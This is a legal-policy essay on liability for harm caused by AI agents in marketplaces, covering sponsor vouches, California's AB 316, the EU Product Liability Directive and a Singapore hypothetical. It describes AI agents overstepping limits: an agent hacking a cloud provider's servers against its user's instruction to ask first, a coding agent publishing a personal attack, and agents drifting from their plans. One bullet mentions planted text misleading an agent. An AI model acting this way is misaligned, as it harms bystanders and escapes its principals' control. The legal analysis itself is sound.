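Suretyship is a promise to pay another person's debt if that person doesn't. A freight broker that agrees to cover whatever the logistics firm fails to pay is a surety, and can later claim the money back from the firm. When the logistics firm vouches for its own AI agent, it takes on its own obligation to pay. It is not a surety for the agent, because an AI agent can't owe a debt.

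### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316 became *Civil Code section 1714.46* on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm as a reason for the law.

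AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. The logistics firm can't defend itself by arguing that the agent cancelled the orders on its own, but it can still argue that the loss was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A sponsor under a strict vouch gives up those arguments too. Srinivasan (2026) points out that AB 316 assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. She wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing what agents do, so that courts don't have to improvise after harm occurs.

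The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and so does one that builds an agent for its own use. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include the developer of the agent's model. The directive covers products that companies first sell or put to use in the EU after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

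Several of the directive's rules would suit a marketplace:

- An injured person can hold all the liable companies jointly and severally liable, and a company that pays can pursue the others.
- A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.
- If an outsider contributed to the harm, for example by planting text that misled a defective agent, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink.
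- If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The last rule resembles the insurance system of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, in which missing records count as a violation. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products.

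However, the directive would not help the 100 sellers. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damaged property, lost data and the losses that follow from these. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. A family could claim for photographs destroyed by a defective agent, but a business could not claim for lost sales. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover money an agent loses, and that JPMorgan's clients bear its agent's losses.

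A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with AI liability more directly, but the EU withdrew it. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist groups are divided. One Green member mocked the view that liability holds back innovation, saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

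American officials have placed responsibility on different parties. In September 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that legal experts don't know whether the builder of a model or the business using it would have to pay.

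Ferguson's remarks fit an earlier position. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson dissented two years ago when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. Together, his two positions would leave more of the responsibility with deployers. Zweifel-Keegan writes that consumer-protection law already covers what a company's agents do, but criminal hacking law may not. That law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

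Members of Congress have proposed three ways to hold developers liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a form of negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the purchasing agent tricked sellers because of a flaw in its model, the sellers might have a claim under the second or third proposal, but the first would help them only if the agent had hacked something.

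### A test case from Singapore

IMDA convened more than 20 legal specialists to consider who should pay when an agent does something nobody expected, using a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. She has told the agent to ask her before doing anything drastic, but it reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks Z's servers without asking her. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

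| Party | What it might have done | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to obey users and refuse illegal acts | It could not know how others would use the model |
| Maker of the browser tool | Blocked harmful websites | The tool worked as designed |
| Company Y | Tested the agent and built in approvals | It warned users that agents may act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Watched the agent | She told it to ask first |

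The victims could fail to prove negligence for several reasons. A court might decide that Company Y had no duty to strangers such as Z's customers, because a duty to everyone on the internet would have no limit. The agent's written reasoning seems to show that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, though such reasoning is an unreliable guide to what caused a model's behaviour. Every party may also have taken reasonable care, even though the agent hacked Z.

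The specialists disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and ignore exactly how it happened. If a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts, the company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that the agent might cause financial losses. Some specialists argued that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so developers, deployers and users all accept the risk. If that were accepted, almost any harm would be foreseeable, and negligence would come close to strict liability.

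Under strict liability, Z and its customers might claim against the developer, Company Y or the deployer, and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. To avoid a long technical dispute, the law could name one party to pay first. Supporters liked how simple this would be for victims. Critics feared that companies would face unlimited claims and that careful developers would be treated like careless ones. One suggested compromise was to limit liability to parties one or two "hops" away, much as a marketplace might charge only the two nearest sponsors in a chain.

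Most of the specialists thought existing law could handle many cases, though proving a claim would be slow and expensive. IMDA makes no recommendations. The specialists included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have an interest in the answer, and none represented victims' organisations.

### Agents as employees and as planners

Legal scholars often start from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Kolt uses it to ask what an AI agent has authority to do, whether it is loyal, what it must tell its principal and when it may delegate. These questions help identify what went wrong. If the logistics firm told its agent to keep several suppliers in reserve, for instance, the firm arguably authorised some of the cancelled orders.

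Kolt also doubts that principals can monitor AI agents as they would human ones, because people can't interpret AI agents' decisions or keep up with the speed and scale of their work. Legal agency also requires the agent's consent. Gabison and Xian doubt that current AI agents can give it, which is one reason other scholars prefer to treat agents as products.

Gabison and Xian find two duties that don't depend on treating the agent as a person. A company must take reasonable care in choosing an agent and then in supervising it. If the logistics firm gives a purchasing job to an agent built for writing advertisements, it may be liable for negligent selection. If its purchasing agent then hires a dishonest price-checking agent, the firm is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision, because it did not choose the second agent itself. A marketplace can use the same distinction when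 agents hire other agents, and hold the deployer responsible for failing to restrict whom its agent may hire.

Yao would divide liability according to how far the agent departed from a plan it shared with its user. When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. When the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, courts can ask who controlled what, as they do with contractors. Yao calls it autonomous drift when the agent changes its own goals without checking, and compares it to an employee's frolic, the legal term for leaving one's duties for personal ends. Strict product liability could then make the developer bear the loss.

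One incident can involve more than one of these stages. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, propose changes and write blog posts, but had not reviewed the attack before it was posted. The operator and the agent arguably shared a plan when the work began, and the agent may have drifted from that plan by the time it published the attack.

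Yao's approach fits the Davos case, in which a man wanted meetings and his agent committed him to an expensive sponsorship. In a marketplace, though, the approach could encourage deployers to write long lists of prohibitions, whether or not they expect their agents to obey them, so that they can more easily claim that an agent drifted. Yao's proposed duties for developers would reduce this problem, because agents would have to check the limits they were given and keep logs.

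### Whether deployers or developers should pay

Deployers choose what their agents do and profit from the work. They are also better placed than developers to take some precautions, such as setting spending limits, since a developer with thousands of customers can't choose the right limit for each.

A second argument for holding deployers liable, made in an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, is that society may want developers to release agents that are imperfect but helpful. Developers would have to explain the risks, and users would be responsible to the extent that they could make an informed decision. By this standard, a bank with its own technical staff should bear more of the loss than Alice. The standard is harder to apply when even the developer can't predict what an agent will do, because a general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly does little to help the bank choose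 precautions.

Developers have the most control over a model's basic behaviour, and only they can repair it for everyone. Suppose 1,000 deployers use a model with a flaw that costs each of them $600 a year in expected sanctions, and the developer could fix it for $200,000. The repair would save the deployers $600,000 in the first year, but none of them would pay for it alone. A developer that bore those losses would make the repair.

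In principle, the parties could reach the same result by contract. Gabison and Xian cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies can divide risks among themselves once the law has settled who is liable. The 1,000 deployers might each pay $300 more for a model whose developer covered the flaw. But IMDA's specialists expect stronger parties to push liability onto weaker ones through their standard terms, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already limit what a customer can recover. Victims outside those contracts have no say in them.

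Legal commentators increasingly see a larger gap in the liability of developers than in that of deployers. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

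Courts have an easier task when one company both builds and deploys an AI system. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users could check them themselves. Google had built and deployed the system, so the ruling doesn't settle how a separate developer and deployer should share a loss.

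It makes sense for a marketplace to charge the deployer first. The marketplace knows who the deployer is and can set the terms of its admission, while working out whether the model was at fault may take months. But the deployer needs an effective right to recover the money from the developer, which current contracts seldom provide. If the deployer lacks that right, it pays for a flaw it can't remove, and the developer has little reason to fix the model.

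### What a vouch adds to the law

The main advantage of a vouch is that it can make a deployer pay for harm spread across many victims who each lost too little to sue. Each of the 100 sellers lost $200, less than it would cost to gather the evidence and prove a case. They could sue as a group, but someone would have to find them and pay the lawyers. If nobody sues, the logistics firm pays nothing for $20,000 of harm. A marketplace that detects half of such violations and charges $40,000 for each one it detects makes the firm pay an average of $20,000 per violation, and needs only one investigation.

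A marketplace that requires vouches also knows in advance which sponsor is responsible and what it owes. In the Singapore case, the victims would have to find out who supplied the model, the tool and the agent before they could decide whom to sue. A sponsor has also agreed to pay for certain violations even if it was careful, so the marketplace doesn't have to prove negligence.

A marketplace that holds a bond can also collect sooner. The South Indian lenders described earlier waited about four years for the money they recovered from cosigners through the courts. The difference is greater across borders. If the logistics firm is in Vietnam and a seller is in Portugal, a Portuguese judgment may be worth little until a Vietnamese court agrees to enforce it. The marketplace already holds the bond. Without one, it too may have to sue in Vietnam, although it can still close the agent's account.

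Finally, a marketplace can penalise conduct that is legal. A buyer may be entitled to cancel an order, but a marketplace where agents constantly reserve and cancel is of little use to sellers. The operator can ban the practice and enforce the ban through vouches without waiting for a new law.

### What a vouch cannot do

A vouch is a contract, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it or lose rights under it. The hospital that couldn't get boxes never joined the marketplace, so it usually can't claim the sponsor's bond, but the vouch doesn't prevent it from suing. The same is true of the strangers whose documents the agent exposed in the Singapore case. A sponsor can therefore pay twice for one violation, first $40,000 to the marketplace and then damages to whoever wins in court.

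A sanction compensates victims only if the marketplace passes the money on, and the amount may not match their losses. If the 100 sellers lost $20,000, the marketplace can repay them from the $40,000 and have money left over. If an agent leaks a seller's customer list and causes $500,000 of harm, the same sanction covers 8% of it, and the victims have to seek the rest through a lawsuit or from an insurer.

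Courts may also refuse to enforce a large sanction. American courts generally expect a sum fixed in a contract to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts allow larger sums, but not ones out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. The $40,000 sanction is twice the sellers' loss because the marketplace misses half of all violations. A sponsor could argue that this is an unlawful penalty for the one violation the marketplace caught, and the marketplace would have to defend the amount as necessary for deterrence. The marketplace could lower this risk by charging the sponsor only for the actual loss and relying on suspension for the rest of the deterrent.

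### When a model changes after the vouch

Suppose the freight broker guaranteed the logistics firm's sanctions after studying the purchasing agent and estimating a 5% chance of a violation. The firm then moves the agent to a new model, and the chance rises to 20%. Surety law has an old rule for guarantors whose risk changes after they sign.

In the English case *Holme v Brunskill* (1878), a guarantor had promised that a tenant farmer would return a flock of sheep in good condition. The landlord and the tenant later agreed, without asking the guarantor, that the tenant would give up a field in exchange for lower rent. The flock deteriorated, but the court released the guarantor. It reasoned that unless a change is obviously trivial or can't harm the guarantor, the guarantor must be free to decide whether to accept it. The American Law Institute's 1996 restatement of suretyship law protects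 guarantors less. It releases the guarantor completely if the change creates a fundamentally different risk, and otherwise only to the extent that the change causes a loss.

If the marketplace approved the new model without asking the broker, the English rule could release the broker from the whole $40,000. A marketplace that preferred the American approach might still charge the broker $10,000, because the risk when the broker vouched was a quarter of the new risk.

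The broker's position is weaker if the developer replaced the model without announcing it. The landlord in the sheep case had agreed to the change, but here neither the marketplace nor the logistics firm did. A court might decide that unannounced updates are part of the risk of backing an AI agent. The logistics firm can't rely on the rule either way, because it is not a surety for its own agent.

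Lenders often avoid these disputes by having guarantors consent in advance to any later change. If a marketplace did the same, sellers would not lose their protection just as an update made an agent more dangerous. But the broker would be vouching for models that didn't exist when it signed, so it would charge more or refuse. A fairer term would require notice of every material change and give the broker a few days to test the agent. If the broker withdrew, the agent would have to return to the old model or leave the marketplace.

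The marketplace would have to define a material change. The EU's directive offers a usable test for products. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. An update that let the agent negotiate with sellers by email would probably qualify, but one that corrected its spelling would not.

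The directive also indicates who should bear the new risk. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but it remains liable for those caused by software updates under its control. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product and then supplies it or puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability. A marketplace could likewise make the developer responsible for its own updates and the logistics firm responsible for any retraining it does.

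Such terms are useful only if a sponsor can show that the model changed, and Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets outsiders check this. The marketplace could therefore admit only agents whose developers sign a record of the model version used for each order, and release the sponsor from the guarantee if the record is missing.
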